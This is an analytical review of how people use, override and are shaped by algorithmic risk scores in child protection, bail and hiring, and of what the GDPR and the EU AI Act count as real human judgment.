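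One way to test this reading is to give people different tools at random and see whether they reach different criteria. Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned two assistants, so both groups should have started with similar views, yet they finished with different ones. If the assistants had only helped people find out what they already thought, the groups should have finished with roughly the same views. A defender could answer that each group heard one side of a real argument and that hearing both sides would have helped. That is a good case for balanced tools, but the participants did not have one, and most could not tell that theirs was one-sided.

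It also matters whether people would stand by the change once they knew about it. People who revised their checks in EvalGen could say what they had changed and why, and the revision applied to every later output. Under the working definition used here, they authored the new criteria, even though the model's outputs had prompted the change. There is less sign that the loan participants would stand by theirs. If the risk score had taught them that they cared more about defaults than they had realised, they should have said afterwards that risk deserved more weight, but they did not.

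A recruiter who sees only the 20 applicants that the software picked from 200 has less chance to work out their own criteria, because people like Candidate A are missing. An employer who wanted recruiters to do this could have them grade a random sample of all 200 applications, with reasons, before anyone saw the ranking.

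## Records of overrides in courts and public agencies

Child protection workers in Douglas County, Colorado, discuss each report of suspected abuse or neglect before they look at the software's risk score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams decided which of 207 reports the agency should investigate. Most agencies keep only the final decision, but these transcripts also show what the workers thought before they saw the score and what they said about it afterwards.

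### A score at the end of the meeting

The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. It uses 460 facts from child protection and public benefits records, but nothing from the new report. At the time, a child with a score below 9 had a less than 5 percent chance of removal, and a child with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance. According to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a summary by the tool's developer, the Centre for Social Data Analytics, the county introduced the tool in February 2019 through a year-long randomised trial, so only some teams could see the scores.

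Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They read the family's history and the new allegation, discussed what to do, and then opened the score. If it matched their decision, they moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question it. Teams also ignored scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". The screen showed the chance of removal at each score, but no team settled on how high that chance had to be to justify a visit.

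Very high and very low scores got more attention. When one contradicted the team's decision, workers usually explained why they thought the score was wrong. Some said it depended too much on the past. One team took no action on a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns about the parents' substance use. Others thought the score gave too much weight to parents' drinking, which the workers discounted unless it endangered the child, such as when a parent drove drunk with the child in the car. Workers also mentioned facts the model lacked, such as a new step-parent in the home or a social worker already helping the family.

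Some of these explanations were mistaken. One worker attributed a low score to the family's only recorded problem, a drink-driving charge, but the model contained no criminal records. The workers had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials. They could have good reasons for a decision and still be wrong about why the score differed from it.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker urged the others to take the child's unexplained cuts more seriously. In the other, a team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable with that decision, so they alerted the colleagues handling the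 open case and proposed a single investigation. Both teams reconsidered evidence they already had. The transcripts don't show whether they raised their estimate of the danger or decided that a smaller danger was enough to act on.

The full trial also found small effects. In a 2025 analysis, Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman found that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, with no matching change for low-risk ones. The trial can't show whether children were better off. Grimon and Mills point out in *Better Together?* (2025) that the trial assigned families again with each new report, so many were in both conditions at different times, and that the pandemic disrupted it. The transcripts are also limited because they come from one county soon after it adopted the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were filming them.

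### Fewer injuries without following the score

Grimon and Mills ran a trial of a similar score in one of Colorado's largest counties, covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Each household stayed in the same group throughout. Teams could choose whether to look at the score, and looked at it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. Yet the teams investigated the same share of reports as before, and the investigation rate at every score, including high scores, was nearly the same with or without the tool.

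The evidence for the health benefit is moderately strong. The fall in injuries just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. An index that combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit just meets it, but the researchers had specified only the six outcomes in advance, not how to combine them. For 11 percent of the children in the group with access, the score was temporarily unavailable when workers looked for it, and these children did no better than the control group, which supports the view that the score itself made the difference.

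Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of a family's history freed workers to think about what had changed. Notes from the meetings show that teams with the score paid more attention to family structure and recent changes in circumstances. The teams also had a different task from the model, which predicts how likely a removal is. They had to decide whether an investigation was warranted and would help. Almost a third of the children with the highest score had had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have achieved little. A child with no history would probably score low, but state law requires an investigation if the allegation is clearly one of sexual abuse.

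A log of agreements and overrides would not have shown this effect, because teams used the score to direct their attention without treating it as a recommendation. It is harder to tell whether their criteria changed, because the notes record what people discussed but not how much each consideration counted towards the decision.

Scores had a more direct effect in a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, reported by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*. Supervisors who received scores ordered more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. These supervisors may have followed the score more because they were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, a question closer to what the score predicts.

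In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a county whose computer system could display scores only in morning meetings. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports, but the effect weakened over time even though recorded use of the tool rose. The reason is hard to identify. Workers may have stopped taking the score seriously, or they may have learned which families tended to score low and begun to treat them the same way in the afternoon, when they had no score. In the second case, the difference between morning and afternoon would shrink as the tool's influence on workers' judgment grew.

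The study can't separate these explanations. Its estimates are also uncertain because the agency's records from before the tool was introduced don't reliably show which meetings took place in the morning, so Haim and Vaithianathan couldn't check whether morning and afternoon decisions already differed. Vaithianathan led the development of this family of tools.

### Correcting faulty scores in Allegheny County

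In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its child protection hotline workers a score based on two predictions, one of whether a child would be removed from home and one of whether there would be another report about the child. Workers saw the higher of the two on a scale from 1 to 20. If the removal prediction was 18 or more, the system also displayed a flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

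For a time, a technical fault replaced some of the model's inputs with zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. When the fault made a score too low, workers investigated more often than they did for other children with the same correct score. Those investigations were also more likely to end with the agency offering the family services or reopening an earlier case, which suggests the workers had good reason for them. The workers had heard the call and could still find the correct information in the family's records.

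This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors in real cases, but the fault did not affect families at random. Families whose scores were too low may have been at greater risk in ways any worker would have noticed. Most of the errors were also small, with only 10 percent of scores off by more than five points. Workers may have found the flag harder to resist than the score. They investigated more often when the fault produced a flag by mistake, but there were only 41 such cases and the difference could be chance.

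These workers were correcting estimates, like the recruiter who knew that Candidate A had moved closer to the office. A worker who notices that a score leaves out a family's earlier reports can override it without disputing what the tool counts as a sign of risk.

Workers also kept racial differences smaller than the tool alone would have made them. After the county introduced the tool, workers investigated 62 percent of reports involving Black children and 53 percent of other reports. If they had investigated only the reports with the highest scores, at the same overall rate, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent. But the nine-point gap was the same as before the county introduced the tool. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers treated the scores of Black children differently, and they attribute the difference between the nine-point gap and the tool's 15-point gap to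 other information that workers considered. Cheng and Stapleton (2022) also found that the county's workers reduced the disparities in the tool's decisions.

It is uncertain whether later staff will be able to correct the tool as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers in the county made decisions closer to the scores than senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. Newer workers may defer to the score more, or they may have learned from it what a dangerous situation looks like. Senior workers also investigated far more reports overall, so the fact that they departed further from the scores doesn't prove that they judged individual cases better. But if the score has shaped what newer workers look for, they will find fewer reasons to disagree with it, and the agency's override rate could fall even if workers feel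 just as free to override.

### Judges and the scores they cite

From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. In a 2018 study, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that their decisions changed sharply at first and then drifted back towards old habits. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, links this drift to weakening official support for the tool. The judges could override the tool and did, but their return to habit is not evidence that they had compared their own standards with the tool's and preferred their own.

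Judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for White defendants, according to research by the economist Alex Albright that Fogliato and colleagues summarise. Judges in counties with a larger White population also followed the recommendations more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention.

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of them. The hearings often lasted about five minutes. Like the workers in Douglas County, one judge found scores most useful when they were very high or very low. Another said scores helped most when there was no time to read the file.

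Judges cited the scores when doing so was convenient. They often opened hearings by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions. When they departed from a score, they described their decision as made "despite the" score and gave their own view of the case. One judge admitted to sometimes using a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Judges worried about releasing someone who then hurt somebody, but faced no similar consequences for detaining someone harmless. A high score therefore helped them justify a restriction, and they could set aside a low one with little risk to themselves.

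A judge who has already decided to detain a defendant may point to a high score as the reason. The court record will show that the judge agreed with the tool, although the tool didn't influence the decision. Esthappan's interviews can't show how often this happens, because they depend on what judges were willing to say about themselves.

Some overrides had a clear reason. In one hearing that Esthappan observed, a judge detained a defendant with a low score because the case involved a gun with an extended magazine. The score did not account for weapons. The judge had described the same concern in an interview several months earlier, so the judge did not invent this criterion to justify the detention.

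Other overrides are harder to defend. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail cases. Most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. They also found, as Esthappan reports, that after events such as the arrest of a released defendant for a violent crime, judges became more likely to impose harsher restrictions than the scores supported in unrelated cases. The judges were applying a different standard after the news, though it seems unlikely that many had chosen to change it.

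### What an override rate leaves out

Poland's labour offices once used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. As with the recruiter who accepted 50 rankings in a row, this rate alone doesn't show how often the clerks would have chosen a different profile without the software, so it doesn't establish that they had no real control.

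Suppose two offices each review 100 files. In the first, reviewers would have disagreed with the tool's result on 30 files if they had not seen its score. After seeing the score, they override six, so 24 disagreements have disappeared. In the second office, reviewers would have disagreed on six files without the score, and they override all six after seeing it. Both offices report an override rate of 6 percent. If *d* is the share of files on which unaided reviewers would disagree with the tool and *o* is the override rate, the share of disagreements that disappeared is (*d* − *o*)/*d*, which is 80 percent in the first office and zero in the second.

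A similar rough calculation is possible for Allegheny County. Before the tool was in use, workers closed 35 percent of the reports that would have qualified for a flag; afterwards, they closed 23 percent of such reports.

| Per 100 files | Disagreements without the tool | Overrides with the tool | Disagreements that vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Second office | 6 | 6 | 0 |
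| Reports qualifying for a flag in Allegheny County | 35 | 23 | 12 |

An override rate of 23 percent doesn't prove independence, because about a third of the earlier disagreements had disappeared. The county's figures compare two periods, so other changes may have contributed, and the fault meant that workers didn't see every flag they should have. Fogliato and colleagues think the tool may have shifted the workers' criteria, as risk scores seem to have done in the experiment with loan decisions.

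The subtraction gives only a net figure, because a reviewer who distrusts the tool may reject a result they would have reached unaided. If four of the six overrides in the first office were such rejections, 28 of the original 30 disagreements would have disappeared. The calculation also doesn't show whether the change was an improvement. The reviewers made 24 fewer mistakes if the tool was right about all 24 files, but if it applied a criterion they had good reason to reject, they gave up their own criterion 24 times.

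Reviewers can also get the result they want without an override. Esthappan cites earlier research on court officers who adjusted the information they entered until the score matched their own view. The Polish profiles depended partly on answers given in an interview with a clerk, so a clerk could have tried to influence the result at that stage. Any such cases would appear in the statistics as agreement.

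In some settings, there is no clear override to count. A Douglas County team that closes a report with a score of 12 has not rejected a recommendation, because the tool doesn't recommend an action at any score. An analyst who decided that scores above 10 favour an investigation would count this closure as an override, while one who set the cut-off at 15 would count it as an agreement. Allegheny County's flag avoids this problem, but only for the reports that qualify for it.

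An agency could find out how many disagreements a tool removes by hiding the score in a random sample of cases, as the Colorado trials did, or by having reviewers record a decision before they see the score. Hiding the score works less well once reviewers have learned its patterns, so the agency would need to start before the tool comes into general use.

### Whether frequent overriding shows authorship

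A high override rate can show that reviewers are using their own criteria, but not that they have examined those criteria. Overrides by the judge who objected to the extended magazine and by the judges who became harsher after a news story would all count toward the rate, but only the first judge had clearly stated a criterion and was prepared to defend it.

The Douglas County workers had more control over the standard than a recruiter with a shortlist of 20, because the score did not remove any report before the team discussed it. They could also say what mattered to them, such as whether a parent's drinking put the child in immediate danger. But they objected to the tool only when it contradicted them. A score that gives too much weight to drinking does so whether or not it supports an investigation. A worker who held this view as a general criterion would sometimes have doubted a score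 that agreed with the team, but Eiermann and colleagues saw nobody do this. Some of the objections may have served to protect a decision the team had already made.

An agency could test this by collecting reasons for agreements as well as overrides. If workers say that earlier investigations make a new visit less useful, the agency can check whether they act on that belief for both low and high scores. It can also compare teams, because two teams that each override 20 percent of scores might do so for opposite reasons. A family's treatment would then depend on which team reviewed its case.

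Angelova and colleagues' result is troubling because most judges seemed to add nothing to the algorithm's predictions, but accuracy is only a partial test when reviewers have aims beyond the outcome being predicted. Kawakami and Sivaraman (2022) note that people disagree about what should count as a correct answer in child maltreatment screening. Removal from home itself depends on officials' decisions, and a family might need help even if removal is very unlikely, so a worker can investigate such a family without misjudging the chance of removal.

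If workers think a tool predicts the wrong thing, only a change to the model will alter the next family's score. Allegheny County dropped its tool's prediction of whether someone would report a child again, and later versions use only the prediction of whether the child will be removed from home. The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that high scores on the dropped measure could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

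Workers' objections could help an agency find such problems if someone with the power to change the model hears them. The Douglas County teams voiced many of their objections, but these were recorded only because the county agreed to film the meetings for the researchers.

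## Hiring data on managers who overrule a test

When a manager hires someone against a test's advice, payroll records later show how long that person stayed. Courts and child protection agencies rarely have such a simple check on their overrides. Hiring data provide the strongest case against relying on human overrides, but that case depends on what counts as a good hire.

### Formula against judgment

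In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, and researchers have repeated the comparison ever since. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish the two methods by how they combine information. In the clinical method, someone considers the information informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. People can still collect the information for the mechanical method, so a formula can include an interviewer's rating.

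Formulas usually predict at least a little better than people do. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33 to 47 percent, depending on the analysis).

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) made the same comparison for jobs and university places, using 25 samples from 17 studies. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with actual outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A formula tends to predict less accurately outside the group it was fitted to, so the last column estimates its performance on new people.

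| Outcome | Judgment | Formula | Formula on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in training | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| University grades | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Formulas accounted for about 19 percent of the differences in job performance between workers, and the experts' judgment for about 8 percent, based on squared correlations. The experts knew the jobs and often had more information than the formula used. There is less evidence for some other outcomes, and the training figures come from only 188 people.

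Kuncel and colleagues think the main problem is inconsistency. A recruiter may weigh skill at 0.7 for one applicant and at 0.5 for the next without meaning to. Earlier research they cite found that a formula built from an expert's own past judgments predicts better than the expert does. The formula can also be simple. In five of the nine samples on job performance, it gave every score equal weight.

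This is an argument against adjusting cases one at a time, but it doesn't settle who should choose the weights. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that where data are scarce, several experts could set the weights and let a formula apply them. Recruiters who did this would be deciding the criteria even if they never overrode a result. But Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) note that practitioners seldom use formulas to combine information, despite robust evidence that formulas match or outperform holistic judgment.

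### Fifteen firms and a coloured score

A manager who overrules a test may know something the test missed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, looked for signs of this in the records of 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service work. They could not name the job but compared it to data entry, test grading and call centre work.

An outside company supplied an online test of technical skills, personality, reasoning and responses to imaginary work situations. It rated 48 percent of applicants green (the best rating), 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. The firms encouraged their human resources managers to consider the colour but let them hire whom they preferred. Locations adopted the test at different times, which allowed a comparison of people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer, so it helped predict how long people would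 stay, and at least some managers were using it.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each of 445 managers went against the test. They counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible given the group of applicants and the number of jobs.

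Suppose four green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The yellow hire went ahead of three unhired greens, which makes three exceptions. The maximum is 14, because if the manager had hired both reds, each would have gone ahead of seven people. The exception rate is therefore 3/14, or 21 percent, close to the actual average of 22 percent.

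Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, which suggests that they did not make exceptions only when they knew better. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with about 6 percent shorter tenure. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that a firm whose managers were at the 10th percentile of exception rates would keep its hires about 15 percent longer than one whose managers were at the 90th.

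Some managers may have faced unusually weak green applicants. To check, Hoffman and colleagues compared the people hired as exceptions with applicants from the same pool who were passed over at first but hired in a later month. When a manager had chosen a red applicant first, the greens who were passed over stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the red hire, and the yellows 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

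The records also don't show who was offered a job. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would wrongly show an exception. But the main result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. The evidence that frequent exceptions led to shorter tenure is therefore fairly good, even though nobody assigned discretion to managers at random.

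### Wrong by tenure

The managers were wrong in the sense that the people they chose left sooner. The test company had built its scores largely on staff turnover and advertised the test as a way to reduce it. Hoffman and colleagues judged the managers by the same outcome. Turnover was a reasonable measure for these employers, because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

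But a short stay doesn't show why the manager disagreed with the test. Suppose a test rates the two candidates from the earlier example on predicted retention alone, so that B is green and A is yellow. A manager hires A for A's skill, and A leaves after two months. The manager may have misjudged how long A would stay. Or they may have expected A to leave early and thought two months of excellent work worth having, in which case their estimate was right and they disagreed with the test's criterion.

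The mathematical model in *Discretion in Hiring* treats both cases as bias. It gives the manager's payoff from hiring someone as

*U* = (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

where *a* is the worker's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that draws the manager to that person, and *k* is the manager's bias. Hoffman and colleagues use *b* to cover both mistaken beliefs and preferences such as a liking for people with shared interests. A manager's considered view that the firm undervalues patience with callers would also fall under *b*. The model suits a firm that has settled what it wants and is deciding how far to trust its managers. It can't help to decide whether the firm wants the right thing.

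Some exceptions may also have served the employer's aim of filling posts on time. Someone at the test company told Hoffman and colleagues that recruiters always have hiring targets, such as 20 new hires by 1 March. A recruiter who was two people short in late February might reasonably take a yellow applicant who could start at once.

The underlying difficulty is that job success has no single agreed measure, which personnel psychologists call the criterion problem. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) reviews its history from 1917. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) points out that a test can predict its chosen outcome well and still do an organisation little good if the outcome is inappropriate. The same volume reports a frequent complaint that researchers use whichever measure is most available. Hoffman and colleagues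 used tenure partly because it was available for every worker.

The problem would matter less if good workers were good at everything. In *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, Viswesvaran and Ones point out that different aspects of performance correlate positively, which suggests a general factor behind them, though researchers disagree about what that factor is. If they are right, a manager whose hires do badly on one measure will often do badly on others too. But many people could still be like A, strong on one measure and weak on another. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, warns that a predictor may improve results in one area of an organisation while harming another.

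The formula's advantage in Kuncel and colleagues' comparison also depends on the outcome being predicted. It is large for job performance but disappears for advancement on the strictest estimate. The comparison used supervisors' ratings to measure job performance, so the formula's advantage there was in predicting another person's judgment.

### Checking another outcome

Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion would be weaker if managers' exceptions improved outcomes other than tenure. They were able to check one such outcome, output per hour (tasks completed, such as calls handled), for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers. The estimated relationship was slightly negative, and an exception rate one standard deviation higher is unlikely to have raised output by more than 1.7 percent of a standard deviation. Workers who stayed longer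 also tended to produce more per hour.

This rules out the most obvious defence, that managers accepted shorter tenure to get faster workers. They may still have been choosing for quality, since a call centre worker can handle many calls without solving anyone's problem. The data had no information on race, sex or age, so they can't show whether exceptions made the workforce more or less diverse. The records also omit the managers' reasons. Error rates, customers' complaints and supervisors' ratings would help answer these questions, as would an experiment that gave discretion to some managers at random.

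Human review may also have benefits that job performance records would not capture. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation when a manager reviewed an AI-based rejection. The paper doesn't treat this as evidence that the manager decided well, and an employer could gain the same goodwill from a review that changed nothing.

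Hoffman and colleagues limit their claim to simple jobs without teamwork. The managers they studied generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to discover that a type of applicant they favoured did badly. Managers may have more useful private knowledge in skilled work. For jobs like those in the study, though, an employer that knowingly chose to aim for low turnover has a good reason to limit how often managers overrule the test. An employer that bought the test without asking what it predicted would first have to decide whether it wants to select for tenure.

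### When software does the interview

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) also judged hires by how long they stayed, but their experiment gave recruiters no recommendation to overrule. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines, and randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The recruiters and the AI followed the same interview guide. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a recruiter reviewed everything and decided.

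Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73 percent of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70 percent of those assigned to a person. Applicants in the AI group were also 17 percent more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later. Much of that gain came from the extra offers, since among people who accepted an offer, the AI group was 6 percent more likely to be employed after a month. Of the company's recruiters who were surveyed, 48 percent had predicted lower retention and 13 percent had predicted higher. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the hires were no less productive. The company had no role in the analysis, though Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

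The company in the experiment told recruiters to apply the same criteria whether a person or an AI had done the interview. But when the AI had done it, recruiters gave the interview score less weight and the language test more. Two applicants with identical scores could therefore have different chances of a job, depending on who interviewed them.

The recruiters had never spoken to the applicants whom the AI interviewed, so they may have trusted their own ratings of those interviews less. That would be a sensible reason to give the ratings less weight, and it would not require a change in their view of what makes a good employee. Still, people made every hiring decision in this experiment, and the weights shifted without anyone telling the recruiters to change them.

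A ranked list might affect recruiters differently, but field experiments on recruiters who use one are scarce. The closest recent evidence comes from selective college admissions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with real applicants, in which admissions officers saw one of two conflicting scores that different models had given the same person. Which score they saw hardly affected their decisions. The officers seem to have treated the score as one input among many, unlike the participants in the University of Washington experiment, who largely followed biased recommendations about equally qualified applicants.

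This is good evidence that the officers did not simply adopt whatever score they saw, but weaker evidence about standards that both models share. If both models had learned to favour applicants from the same kind of school, replacing one score with the other would not show whether the officers had learned to favour them too.

### A screen that rewards uncertainty

Recruiters have even less chance to apply their own standards when software decides which applicants they meet. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications for business and data analysis jobs at a large US company. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants based on their applications alone, and 90 percent of interviews did not lead to a hire.

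Li and colleagues used these records to simulate two screening models. A conventional model ranks applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. An exploring model ranks them by the highest plausible estimate of that chance. If the estimate is 12 percent, give or take 2 points, for one applicant and 10 percent, give or take 6, for another with an unusual background, the conventional model ranks the first higher. The exploring model ranks the second higher because 16 percent exceeds 14. It then uses the interview result to improve its estimates for similar people.

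| Who or what selects for interview | Black and Hispanic share of those selected | Share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Both models predicted the same outcome, and neither had a diversity target. The Black and Hispanic share was almost six times as high when uncertainty counted in an applicant's favour. A designer would decide whether to count uncertainty this way before any recruiter saw a list.

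The models' high hiring rates don't show whether they recognised good workers better than the recruiters did. Li and colleagues define a good applicant as one who meets the company's hiring criteria, "whatever that may be", and accepts its offer. At this company, a team votes after the interviews, using a rubric that includes cultural fit. The models were therefore better than the recruiters at predicting the team's votes. If the team undervalued people returning from a career break, a model that rarely selected them would look accurate. Li and colleagues also had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of hires. The models' scores were positively related to both, but Li and colleagues describe this evidence as noisy.

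### Applicants nobody hired

The two models' hiring rates are estimates because the company never interviewed most of its applicants. Economists call this a selective labels problem, since the outcomes exist only for people whom someone selected. Li and colleagues approached it in three ways:

1. They looked only at people the company had interviewed. Those with high model scores were much more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' apparent preferences had almost no relationship to who was hired.
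2. They estimated results for the others from similar people who had interviews. This works only if recruiters did not act on relevant facts missing from the data, which is plausible here because they saw little beyond the written application and never met the applicants.
3. They used the fact that the company assigned applications to screeners at random, and that some screeners were stricter than others. If screeners could spot promise that the data missed, the strict ones should have picked better applicants. They did not.

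The models do better under all three approaches, which makes the result more credible. But the approaches concern whether the company would have hired someone, so they can't show how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Hoffman and colleagues' comparison with passed-over applicants has a similar gap, because it includes only those who were still available and whom the firm later hired.

Bommasani and colleagues found that 4 percent of people who applied to ten positions that used pymetrics' game-based tests were not recommended for any of them. The share rejected everywhere fell as people applied to more positions, but more slowly than chance would predict. If every employer followed the recommendations, nobody would find out how well these people would have done the jobs, and the vendor could not use their performance to correct its models.

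Overrides can supply some of the missing results for low-scoring applicants. Hoffman and colleagues found that, among hires who had left, those with red scores had stayed 92 days on average, compared with 122 for those with green scores. They could make this comparison only because managers had hired people with red scores. But managers choose their exceptions for their own reasons, so these hires are a poorer check on the test than a few low-scoring applicants hired at random.

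## What laws and courts accept as real human judgment

Two managers use software that ranks job applicants. One reads every application before hiring the top-ranked applicant, and the other hires the same person without reading any. Some laws apply only when software made the decision, so lawmakers and judges have to say whether the second manager decided anything. The answer could depend on whether a person was able to change the result, whether they judged the case independently, or where the criteria came from. Most existing rules rely on the first two.

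### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

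Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A decision is still "solely" automated if someone routinely applies a score without any real influence on the result, as when an employer has someone simply click "approve" on every ranking.

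In the earlier example, software ranked 200 applicants and the recruiter saw 20. The 180 rejections probably fall under Article 22, since nobody looked at those applications and denying someone a job opportunity counts as a significant effect under the guidelines. If the recruiter reads the other 20 applications properly, the article does not cover those decisions, even though the recruiter has never seen the weights that produced the ranking.

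In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, the agency described its method in general terms but treated the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the banks made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

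The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the bank alone would have owed the applicant an explanation, which SCHUFA could have given but the bank couldn't. Candidate A's recruiter, like the bank, can't say why the software gave the score it did, in this case a predicted retention of 40. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose score largely determines who gets an interview could be making decisions under Article 22, although the judgment concerned credit and the Court has not applied it to hiring.

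The "draws strongly" standard tests how much a score affects the decision, and it has the same weakness as an override rate. A bank that investigated every borrower itself might also refuse nearly everyone with a poor score, and the Court did not say how to tell that bank from one that simply follows the score.

A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned what people can learn about the criteria. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets,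 it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

In A's case, such an explanation might be that the retention score would have been 70 without the two-year gap in employment. A would then know which criterion to dispute, and Article 22 gives A a right to contest the decision. But neither judgment requires the vendor or the employer to justify penalising gaps, or to stop doing so for the next applicant.

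### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this task must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
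- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles require more than the power to reject a result. For example, a recruiter who is free to reject a ranking but has never learned where the scores tend to fail would not meet the requirements.

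Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since teaching people about it prevented only some of the errors in Skitka's flight simulator. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka found no benefit from having students work in pairs, but those students worked together, and separate checks may be more effective.

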